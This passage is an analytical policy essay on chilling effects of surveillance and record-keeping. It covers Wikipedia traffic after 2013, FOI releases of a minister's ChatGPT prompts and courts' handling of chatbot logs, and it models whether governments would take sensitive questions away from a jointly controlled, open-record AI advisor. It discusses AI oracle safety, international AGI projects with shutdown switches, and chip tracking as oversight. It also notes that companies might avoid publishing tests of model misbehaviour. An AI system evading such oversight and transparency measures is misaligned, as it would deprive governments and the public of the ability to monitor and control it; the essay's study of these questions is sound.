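In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) looked for the same response among Wikipedia readers. He picked 48 English-language articles that matched terrorism keywords on the Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell 19 percent, from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards.

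A simple average can hide a trend, so Penney fitted one straight line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after it. The gap between the lines measures the immediate change, and the difference in their slopes shows whether the change lasted. The article on Hamas distorted both lines because its readership jumped during two wars in Gaza. Leaving it out reduced the estimated immediate drop from 34 to 24 percent.

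| Wikipedia articles | Immediate change, June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism (without Hamas) | −24% |
| 30 on terrorism that raters found most sensitive | −26% |
| All English-language articles | −15% |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and related subjects | −19% |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges and ports | −2% |

Wikipedia as a whole lost readers that month, so at most 10 or 11 points of the drop were specific to the terrorism articles. The trends differed more clearly, because views of the 47 terrorism articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month and then fell by about 26,000 a month, while traffic to Wikipedia as a whole kept growing.

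The domestic security articles are an awkward comparison for Penney, who expected the disclosures not to affect them. Their views fell by about 91,000 in June, compared with 226,000 for the 30 sensitive articles, but the percentage drops were closer, at 19% and 26%. Penney calls the drop for the security articles statistically insignificant, but the accompanying table lists a p-value of 0.010, which would normally count as significant. The drop became insignificant only after Penney corrected for the tendency of one month's traffic to resemble the next, which barely changed the result for terrorism.

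These figures became evidence when the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA. In *Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, Penney (2018) told the court that greater awareness of surveillance had reduced views of sensitive articles. The Justice Department hired a statistician to reply, and in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, Salzberg (2019) objected mainly to the timing. Views of the terrorism articles peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, and were already falling in May, before PRISM became public. A method that allows for only one turning point, in June, will make a decline that started earlier look as if it began in June.

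Penney had also counted only views from desktop computers. Salzberg estimated that mobile devices accounted for 12 percent of Wikipedia's views in January 2012 and 32 percent in August 2014. If total readership had stayed level, that shift would have cut desktop views by 23 percent. The shift was gradual, so it can explain some of the downward slope but not a sudden drop. A Wikimedia employee had testified that readership usually dips in summer, when students are away, and Penney's equation did not account for this. After a rough correction for mobile views, Salzberg found that readership in 2015 and 2016 was at or above its level in 2012 to 2014.

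Salzberg was working for the defendant and did not offer a better model, so these criticisms do not prove that nobody avoided the articles, but they do make a lasting effect doubtful. They apply less to the Google result, because its placebo test accounts for seasonal changes and its ten-week window begins more than two weeks after the bombing. However, Salzberg noted that a 2017 version of Marthews and Tucker's paper seemed to find a smaller, statistically insignificant effect once it controlled for more variables. In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, a chapter from the same year, Marthews and Tucker were more confident, arguing that the debate could move on from whether the effect exists to what to do about it.

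The Hamas article had about 72,000 views in an ordinary month and 1.2 million in July 2014, a year after the disclosures. When readers had a pressing reason to look something up, fear of the NSA clearly did not stop most of them. Raters had not considered Hamas an especially risky subject, though, so this is weak evidence about more dangerous questions.

### What people said they would do

Surveys from the same years suggest bigger changes than the traffic data do. Penney asked 415 internet users to rate the 48 terrorism subjects on a five-point scale. The average rating was only 1.95 for how likely reading about them was to cause trouble with the government, but 2.62 for how likely the respondent was to avoid them if the government were monitoring people online. Marthews and Tucker cite a 2013 survey by the writers' organization PEN, in which 28 percent of the members who replied said they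 had censored themselves.

In a Pew survey, 87 percent of American adults had heard of the surveillance programs, and about a third of those had changed how they used the phone or the internet, according to a press report reposted by Strategic Study India (2016). About 13 percent avoided certain terms online, and 14 percent said they talked more face to face instead of by phone.

These answers are predictions or recollections, and it is easy to tell a pollster that one values privacy. But a fall of 5 or 10 percent in searches is an average over everyone, including people who had never thought about the matter, so a small minority may have changed their searches a great deal.

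The searchers also had little reason to expect that anyone would look at their queries, let alone publish them. An official whose questions will certainly be read by others has more to lose by asking them, but may also need the answers more. The studies of 2013 measure neither difference, so their percentages can't be applied to governments.

### A minister's ChatGPT record

In January 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told an interviewer that he often had conversations with ChatGPT. Chris Stokel-Walker, a reporter for New Scientist, wondered whether freedom of information law would cover them. Precedent suggested it would not. The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* explains that officials had refused to release ministers' search histories on the grounds that a search does not produce new information. That reasoning may not apply to a chatbot, which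 writes an answer.

Kyle's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), withheld his full history in February, according to its *FOI2025-00038* (2025). Law Society of Ireland's *FOI act could cover use of AI tools* (2025) attributes the refusal to personal conversations in the record. In March the department released a handful of exchanges that Kyle had held in his official capacity and withheld the private ones.

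The questions were harmless and slightly embarrassing. Kyle had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts would help him reach a wide audience. City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* adds that he had asked it to define "antimatter", "quantum" and "digital inclusion". Looking up unfamiliar words is sensible, but the minister responsible for quantum technology would probably not have asked a room full of physicists what "quantum" meant, and he had no reason to think that reporters would read his question. Nearly three months later, a software developer was still using one of Kyle's prompts as an example of a poorly thought-out prompt (Willison (2025), in *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle*).

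Later requests mostly failed. Stokel-Walker wrote in December 2025 that researchers in Canada, Australia and elsewhere had asked for advice on making similar requests, but that governments increasingly relied on legal exceptions to refuse them. A request in April showed that Feryal Clark, Britain's minister for AI, had not used ChatGPT in her official capacity, although she had praised its benefits. Stokel-Walker also asked for DSIT's internal messages about the original story, which the department refused as vexatious. In his experience, the government had become "cagier" about its use of AI.

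Thousands of British officials used Redbox, a chatbot built for the civil service, but departments told New Scientist that they kept no record of what people typed, so there was nothing to release. Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025) quotes Jon Baines, a data protection specialist at the law firm, who found this surprising and thought it would often be good practice to keep such records, even where the law did not require it.

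The timing is too unclear to show that all this was a retreat from the record. Nobody has shown that departments stopped keeping Redbox prompts because of the Kyle story, and Clark may never have used ChatGPT for work. The Scottish Government (2025) said it had sent its officials and ministers no guidance or correspondence about ChatGPT since the story appeared. The best-documented change is that officials became less willing to release records. We can only guess whether ministers now type different questions or use a private account for the awkward ones.

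### City officials, deleted chats and the courts

American cities released far more. In 2025 reporters for the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX used Washington State's public records law to obtain thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from officials in Everett and Bellingham. The officials had used it to draft social media posts, speeches, policy documents and replies to residents. Drafting requests reveal less than questions about what to do, though they can still embarrass an official who signs a warm letter that ChatGPT wrote. The logs predate the reporting, so they show how officials wrote when few of them expected anyone else to read the logs. Logs from the following year would be needed to tell whether officials became more careful.

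In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had erased themselves. The order covered most consumer accounts but not those of large business customers, and the duty to keep new chats ended that September. The order did not make any conversations public, but users learned that chats they deleted might be kept. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 500 million that spring to 800 million in October, so the order did not drive people away in large numbers, though these totals don't measure what users left out of their questions.

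Two American rulings in February 2026 dealt with people who had consulted a chatbot about their own legal problems. In New York, Judge Jed Rakoff held that prosecutors could use documents that a fraud defendant, Bradley Heppner, had produced with Anthropic's Claude before his arrest. Rakoff rejected the defense's claim of attorney-client privilege because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's terms did not promise confidentiality, and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. In Michigan, a magistrate judge refused to make a woman representing herself hand over her ChatGPT material, treating it as her own preparation for the case.

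The rulings are compatible because they involve different protections and facts, but a person with a legal problem could not easily have predicted either. Law firms responded by warning clients not to discuss their cases with public chatbots. The warnings are good evidence of what lawyers expect to happen to such records, but they don't show that clients have stopped asking.

### Hiding AI use at work

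Employees have reason to avoid a recorded tool because their employer may read the log. Many use tools their employer has not approved. In a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries, 78 percent of those who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. A 2025 survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 57 percent of employees who used AI at work had hidden it and presented the output as their own. Almost half said they had broken company policy, for example by uploading sensitive company information to public chatbots.

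Neither survey can show that logging drives people to outside tools. Many employers offered no approved chatbot at the time, and a familiar one on a personal phone is convenient, as WhatsApp was for the bankers whose firms paid fines over unrecorded messages. Both surveys were also run by companies that sell AI products or advice about them, and both rely on what people admit. To measure the effect of the log, an employer would have to give similar staff the same chatbot, tell only some of them that managers could read their questions, and compare what the two groups asked.

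Microsoft's survey suggests that one motive is concern for reputation. Of the people who used AI at work, 52 percent were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks, and 53 percent worried that doing so made them look replaceable. Economists describe the same concern in their models of committees, where people hide whatever might suggest that they are less able. An approved tool with a complete log would meet the employer's need for security but would not relieve employees' worry about looking replaceable.

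## Whether an open-record AI advisor would lose the important questions

An open-record AI advisor would show its log at once to all the governments that jointly controlled and used it. No government could then secretly use a very capable system against the others, and all of them could check whether its answers favored the country that had built it. But they might ask it only about routine matters such as crop yields and take their serious questions elsewhere.

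### Who has proposed such an advisor

Few people have advocated this exact rule. Its parts come from two separate bodies of writing, one about AI that only answers questions and one about AI that several governments own jointly.

Researchers call a system that only answers questions an "oracle". Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote the main early paper on oracles in 2012, and Bostrom returned to the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Much of the discussion was about whether an oracle would be safe. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that a system needs goals of some kind even to decide how to think about a question. It also notes Bostrom's point that people could misuse an oracle that works as intended, so it matters who can ask it questions.

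The idea is still current. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites a 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "Scientist AI" that would build theories and answer questions without acting in the world. The paper also describes a problem for any oracle with more than one user. Advice that helps one side defend itself may also tell it how to sabotage the other, which leaves open which side the system should favor.

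Plans for jointly owned AI mostly cover who builds it, who pays and who votes. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites a proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the work people do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several other proposals, including a "CERN for AI" named after the physics laboratory that European governments share. Cooperation is awkward even among allies, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists joint decision-making, sharing access and security among the drawbacks of including them in an American project.

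*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, is one of the most detailed plans for such a project. Its model is Intelsat, the intergovernmental body set up to own a satellite network. Nine countries would found the project, and the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Every founder would have a switch that could shut down the data centers. The draft treaty has no rule about who may read a member's questions to the AI.

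The closest thing to a published record of questions is in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) covered in July. It proposes that the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040 and make all AI research public. A supplement, the *ai 2040 transparency plan*, describes a public database that would log everything going into or out of the data centers where companies develop new models, including queries from members of the public. But the database would not log most ordinary use, because people could consult chatbots that keep no record, as long as those chatbots ran on a model somewhat behind the best available. A finance ministry could therefore get private advice from a slightly older model.

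Governments have so far been readiest to cooperate on science. In October 2026 the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative to use "Super Intelligence" to speed up discovery and widen researchers' access to computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). The initiative does not involve a shared AI advisor.

The closest match may be Darnton's short story *The Oracle of Delphi, Indiana*, in which a joint US-Chinese authority controls two oracles. Three officials from each country, with a Dutch representative presiding, supervise what anyone tells the machines, and the authority vets every answer before release. The deputy director slips in alone to ask for a cure for his dying wife. An oracle has already supplied the cure, but the authority will not finish vetting it in time. He breaks the rules to avoid the wait and doesn't seem to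 mind who reads the question. Fiction isn't evidence, but the story illustrates how burdens other than publicity, such as delay, could also drive an urgent question off the record.

### The argument and its premises

The argument that governments would take their important questions elsewhere has five premises: publication discourages them from asking, it does so most for consequential questions, another channel exists, that channel is good enough, and its use would go unseen. If all five hold, the record fills with routine questions.

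**Publication discourages sensitive questions.** People cut back on sensitive Google searches in 2013 when they had only a vague idea that an agency might see them. A government would know for certain that its rivals were reading its questions, and the rivals could use AI to search every one for signs of its plans. The *ai 2040 transparency plan* warns that AI companies might similarly avoid research that makes them look bad, such as tests of how their models misbehave, if they could not hide the results. It also observes that governments rarely like giving rivals information that the rivals could use against them.

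But publication sometimes benefits the asker. A government that asks on the record whether its planned dam would dry up a neighbor's river shows good faith, and the neighbor receives the same answer. Other members may also spot a mistake in the advice. The *ai 2040 transparency plan* favors openness mainly because more people could then find the flaws in a company's safety claims. For questions like the one about the dam, the benefits of publication could outweigh the harms.

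The harm from publishing an exchange with an AI advisor depends on how much the asker gains from knowing something others don't. That gain is large for many questions about war, diplomacy and financial crises, but not because the questions are important. How to treat a new disease may be the most important question a government asks all year, and the government loses little if others read the answer. The lowest price a negotiator should accept for a fishing license is a minor matter, but the answer is worthless once the buyer has seen it. High stakes do add to the harm, because they give other governments more reason to study the question and act on it.

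*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* describes another problem, which researchers call performativity, in which advice can change the outcome it is about. If investors read a forecast that a currency will fall, they sell the currency, and it falls. An open record lets many more people read the forecast and react to it.

Governments can already take their questions to civil servants, intelligence agencies, outside experts and commercial chatbots. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) searched documents from American and Chinese government sources for traces of AI-assisted writing. It found almost none in 2021, but by 2026 four of the ten sources had statistically significant signs. Officials who draft press releases with a chatbot also have the means to ask it how to handle a crisis, though that is a very different use.

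Governments also resist outside limits on how they use AI. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that the US government gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept "all lawful use" of its models or face penalties such as designation as a supply-chain risk. By Anthropic's account, the two sides disagreed over only two exceptions. A government that will not let a supplier restrict its use of AI may also refuse to let other governments decide where it seeks advice, although a treaty, unlike a supplier's policy, would bind its rivals too.

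A ban on competing AI projects would reduce governments' alternatives to an open-record advisor but not eliminate them. Forethought's draft treaty forbids members to train a model using more than 10²⁷ computing operations without the project's approval. Members could still use any existing model and any smaller one they build later. The draft also lets countries in good standing buy access to some of the project's own models. If that access were private, governments could get the shared advisor's answers without a record, and very few would choose to have one. The founders of an open-record advisor would therefore have to refuse to sell private access to the same model.

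**Members may have a good enough alternative.** A weaker system will do for many questions, and a ministry's own experts may know confidential facts that it would never type into a shared system. Members may also distrust the shared advisor, especially if one country holds most of the votes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that advisors could differ in character, with some happy to advance a politician's narrow interests and others willing to give only advice that benefits society. A jointly controlled advisor would probably refuse to help one member outmaneuver another, so that member would be better off with a weaker system that agreed to help.

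This premise weakens as the shared system becomes more capable than its competitors. Forethought suggests that the joint project should pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. Someone facing a national emergency might accept a good deal of exposure to get the best advice available.

**Its use would go unseen.** The argument needs this premise only if members forbid other channels or would think less of a government that used them. Otherwise the government would have no reason to hide its use of them. Big AI projects are hard to conceal. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the United States and China could trace 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, then move them to licensed data centers that auditors from the other side could inspect. In *additional research for plan a*, a member of the project acknowledges substantial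 uncertainty about secret projects. But answering a minister's question takes far fewer chips than training a powerful model, so the untraced 1.5 percent could be used to answer a great many questions. Chip inspections also wouldn't detect a phone call to a professor. A leak could still expose a government, as leaks exposed the Security Council's secret straw polls.

### A simple model

A small calculation can show how these premises combine. All the numbers are invented. Suppose an answer is worth v to the government that asks, and publication costs it a fraction k of that value. Another channel would provide a fraction q of the value, and using it carries an expected penalty d, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the punishment. The government compares

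on the record: v − kv

through the other channel: qv − d

The other channel is better when qv − d is greater than v − kv, which simplifies to (q + k − 1)v > d. If q + k is above 1, governments will take any question worth more than d/(q + k − 1) off the record. If q + k is 1 or less, they will keep every question on the record, however valuable it is.

Take q = 0.6, k = 0.8 and d = 1. The threshold is 1/0.4, or 2.5.

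| Value of the answer | Gain on the record | Gain through the other channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

The penalty keeps the small questions on the record. It is the same for every question, so it outweighs the benefit of privacy when little is at stake but hardly matters when a lot is. Without it, people would ask all the questions in the table off the record.

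An open-record advisor could lose much of its value by losing only a few questions. Suppose governments have 1,000 questions in a year, of which 900 are worth 0.5 each, 90 are worth 2 and 10 are worth 50. Only the last ten exceed the threshold, so the advisor would still receive 99 percent of the questions. But those ten account for 500 of the total value of 1,130, or 44 percent. Counting the questions it receives would therefore greatly understate the loss.

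A much better shared advisor can reverse the result because it makes the alternative worse by comparison. If q falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the threshold for leaving rises from 2.5 to 10. At q = 0.1, q + k is 0.9, which is below 1, so no questions leave. With k at 0.8, the shared advisor has to be at least five times as useful as the alternative to keep every question. Twice as useful would be enough if publication removed only half of an answer's value, but no advantage would be enough if it removed all of it.

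A ban can work by raising the penalty. If d rises from 1 to 40, the threshold becomes 100 and all 1,000 questions stay. But under any fixed penalty, a valuable enough question would still be worth the risk. To keep every question, the expected penalty must rise with the answer's value, and in this example it must be at least 40 percent of that value. If members caught one violation in ten, the punishment would have to be at least four times the answer's value.

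Bans can also reduce q by preventing good alternatives from being built. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty of this kind, led at first by the United States and China, with technical divisions for tracking chips, verifying how their owners use them and controlling research. The treaty has a different purpose and includes no shared advisor. But if such a treaty stopped everyone from building advanced AI except for an open-record advisor, members would have little choice but to use that advisor or rely on older systems and human experts. Governments seem unlikely to accept so strict a regime just to protect a record of their questions.

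The model leaves out a third choice, not asking at all. This matters when k is above 1, because asking on the record then does more harm than good. The government will use the other channel for questions worth more than d/q and ask nobody about the rest, so the exact size of k no longer matters.

### Three questions

The model's results for particular questions depend heavily on k. The table again uses a penalty of 1, and the values of k are guesses.

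| Question | Assumed k | If the other channel is fairly good (q = 0.6) | If it is poor (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's weakness | 1.2 | Leaves if worth more than 1.7 | Leaves if worth more than 10 |
| A possible bank run | 3 | Leaves if worth more than 1.7 | Leaves if worth more than 10 |
| The same bank question, published a year later | 0.2 | Stays | Stays |
| A vaccine | 0.1 | Stays | Stays |
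| A vaccine for an outbreak not yet announced | 0.7 | Leaves if worth more than 3.3 | Stays |

A defense minister might want to know where a rival's air defenses are weakest. If the rival is a member, it can read the exchange and learn both that the minister is interested and which weaknesses to repair. Wording the question defensively may not help, because an analysis of how the rival could attack is also useful to the rival. The minister will ask a private system or the intelligence services instead, however good the shared advisor is. The founders may be content with that, since they presumably did not build a joint system to help members attack one another, but they lose the warning that a hostile question would have given them.

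The finance ministry's question is harder, because the other members might want to help. The ministry suspects that a large bank is about to fail and wants to know whether to guarantee deposits or close the banks for a few days. If word gets out, depositors will rush to withdraw their money, and the question itself may cause the bank to fail. Members could promise to keep the record among themselves, but many officials in many capitals would have read it, and any of them could leak it.

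Delaying publication by a year would solve much of this problem, because by then the bank would have failed or survived and the question could do little damage. But the other governments would have to wait a year to learn what the advisor had told one of them, and the proposal is meant to give them that information immediately. Independent auditors could instead read the questions at once and in confidence. *total research transparency would be nice*, written by an employee of the AI testing organization METR, reaches a similar compromise about AI research. It calls full publication "a very tall order" and expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors. Auditors would reduce the harm to the ministry, though the other members would have to trust them.

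A health ministry has little reason to hide a question about which vaccine design would work best against a known disease. Other countries will benefit from the answer, and their scientists may correct it. Members would therefore still ask some important questions on the record, not only routine ones, where their interests coincide. They might value an advisor limited to such questions, and the countries that endorsed the October science initiative evidently see some use in sharing.

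Countries can become rivals over health questions. A ministry that has found the first cases of a new disease may fear travel bans and lost exports and hold back its question for a week or two, when other countries most need the information. Commercial interests can also interfere. In Darnton's story, a vaccine for Alzheimer's disease takes twelve years to reach the public because legislators insist that only American and Chinese companies make it.

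### Staying on the record but saying less

Governments could also keep using the advisor while telling it less. The finance ministry might ask about "medium-sized banks in a small open economy" and leave out the bank it has in mind. Suppose vague wording halves the value of an answer, and publication then removes a fifth of what remains. The government gets 0.4v, compared with 0.2v for the exact question in the earlier example. The threshold for leaving the record rises from 2.5 to 5, so more questions stay on it. But the advice is worse, and members may conclude that the advisor is less capable than it is.

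An official could split a sensitive question into harmless parts and ask them weeks apart. One part might be about deposit insurance, another about the legal power to close banks and a third about a bank's foreign debts. The advisor would answer each part without knowing what connects them, so it might miss the consideration that mattered most. Other governments could also use AI to fit the published questions together. Splitting works better if friendly governments each ask a part, but then more people know the secret.

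Asking through staff hides how much a question matters. If the record names only the country, a question from a junior official looks the same as one from the prime minister. If it names individuals, the prime minister can have an assistant or a university ask instead. The prime minister then gets the answer secondhand and cannot easily follow up, much like the American commissioners who sent assistants to confer because they could not meet.

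Members would ask some questions only so that other members could read them. A government that already knows its neighbor has broken a fishing agreement could ask the advisor whether the neighbor's catch is legal, so that every member receives the answer. Speeches in the Security Council's public meetings often serve the same purpose. A ministry could also ask about a dozen banks to hide its concern about one. Both kinds of question would make the record look serious even after members had stopped asking sincere ones.

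Comparing the record with what governments later did would therefore be a better way to find out whether they were asking elsewhere than counting questions by subject. If a country closed its banks in May and the record contained no question about banking from that country in April, its officials probably took advice somewhere else. One such case could have an innocent explanation, such as a decision made too quickly to consult the advisor, but repeated gaps before major decisions would be hard to explain away.

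### Where the Fed and the Security Council are poor guides

Most of the theory developed to explain the FOMC is about people who want to seem competent to outsiders. Governments worry instead about losing money, territory or a negotiation if a rival learns what they are planning. So models in which members prepare more or hide their doubts to protect a reputation do not explain much about why a state would avoid the record. They still apply to the official who types the question, as Britain's technology secretary found when reporters obtained his ChatGPT prompts. The Security Council is the closer comparison because its members speak for governments.

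The FOMC's transcripts also come out long after the decisions they record, whereas an advisor that released questions immediately would expose plans that governments had not yet carried out. FOMC members became more guarded despite the delay, so officials who expected rivals to read their words the same day would probably be even more guarded. The Council is again the closer comparison because it publishes records of its public meetings almost immediately.

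Committee members also need cooperation to talk off the record. Greenspan had to visit other governors, and diplomats need colleagues who will join them in the consultations room. Somebody who wants advice from an AI can switch to another system alone, without persuading anyone or being missed. Committee members must eventually return to the official setting, because the FOMC's votes and the Council's resolutions count only there, whereas governments can act on private advice without ever going back to the shared advisor. In these respects, it would probably be easier to take questions away from an open-record advisor than from either committee.

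The Fed's experience may also overstate the risk that an open-record advisor would lose the important questions. A private conversation with a colleague was at least as useful to a Fed governor as a speech in the meeting, and Laurence Meyer thought the unrecorded exchanges were better. In the model's terms, q was close to 1. Governments that left the shared advisor would have to rely on whatever else they had, and if the advisor's answers were far better than anything available privately, many would accept the open record.
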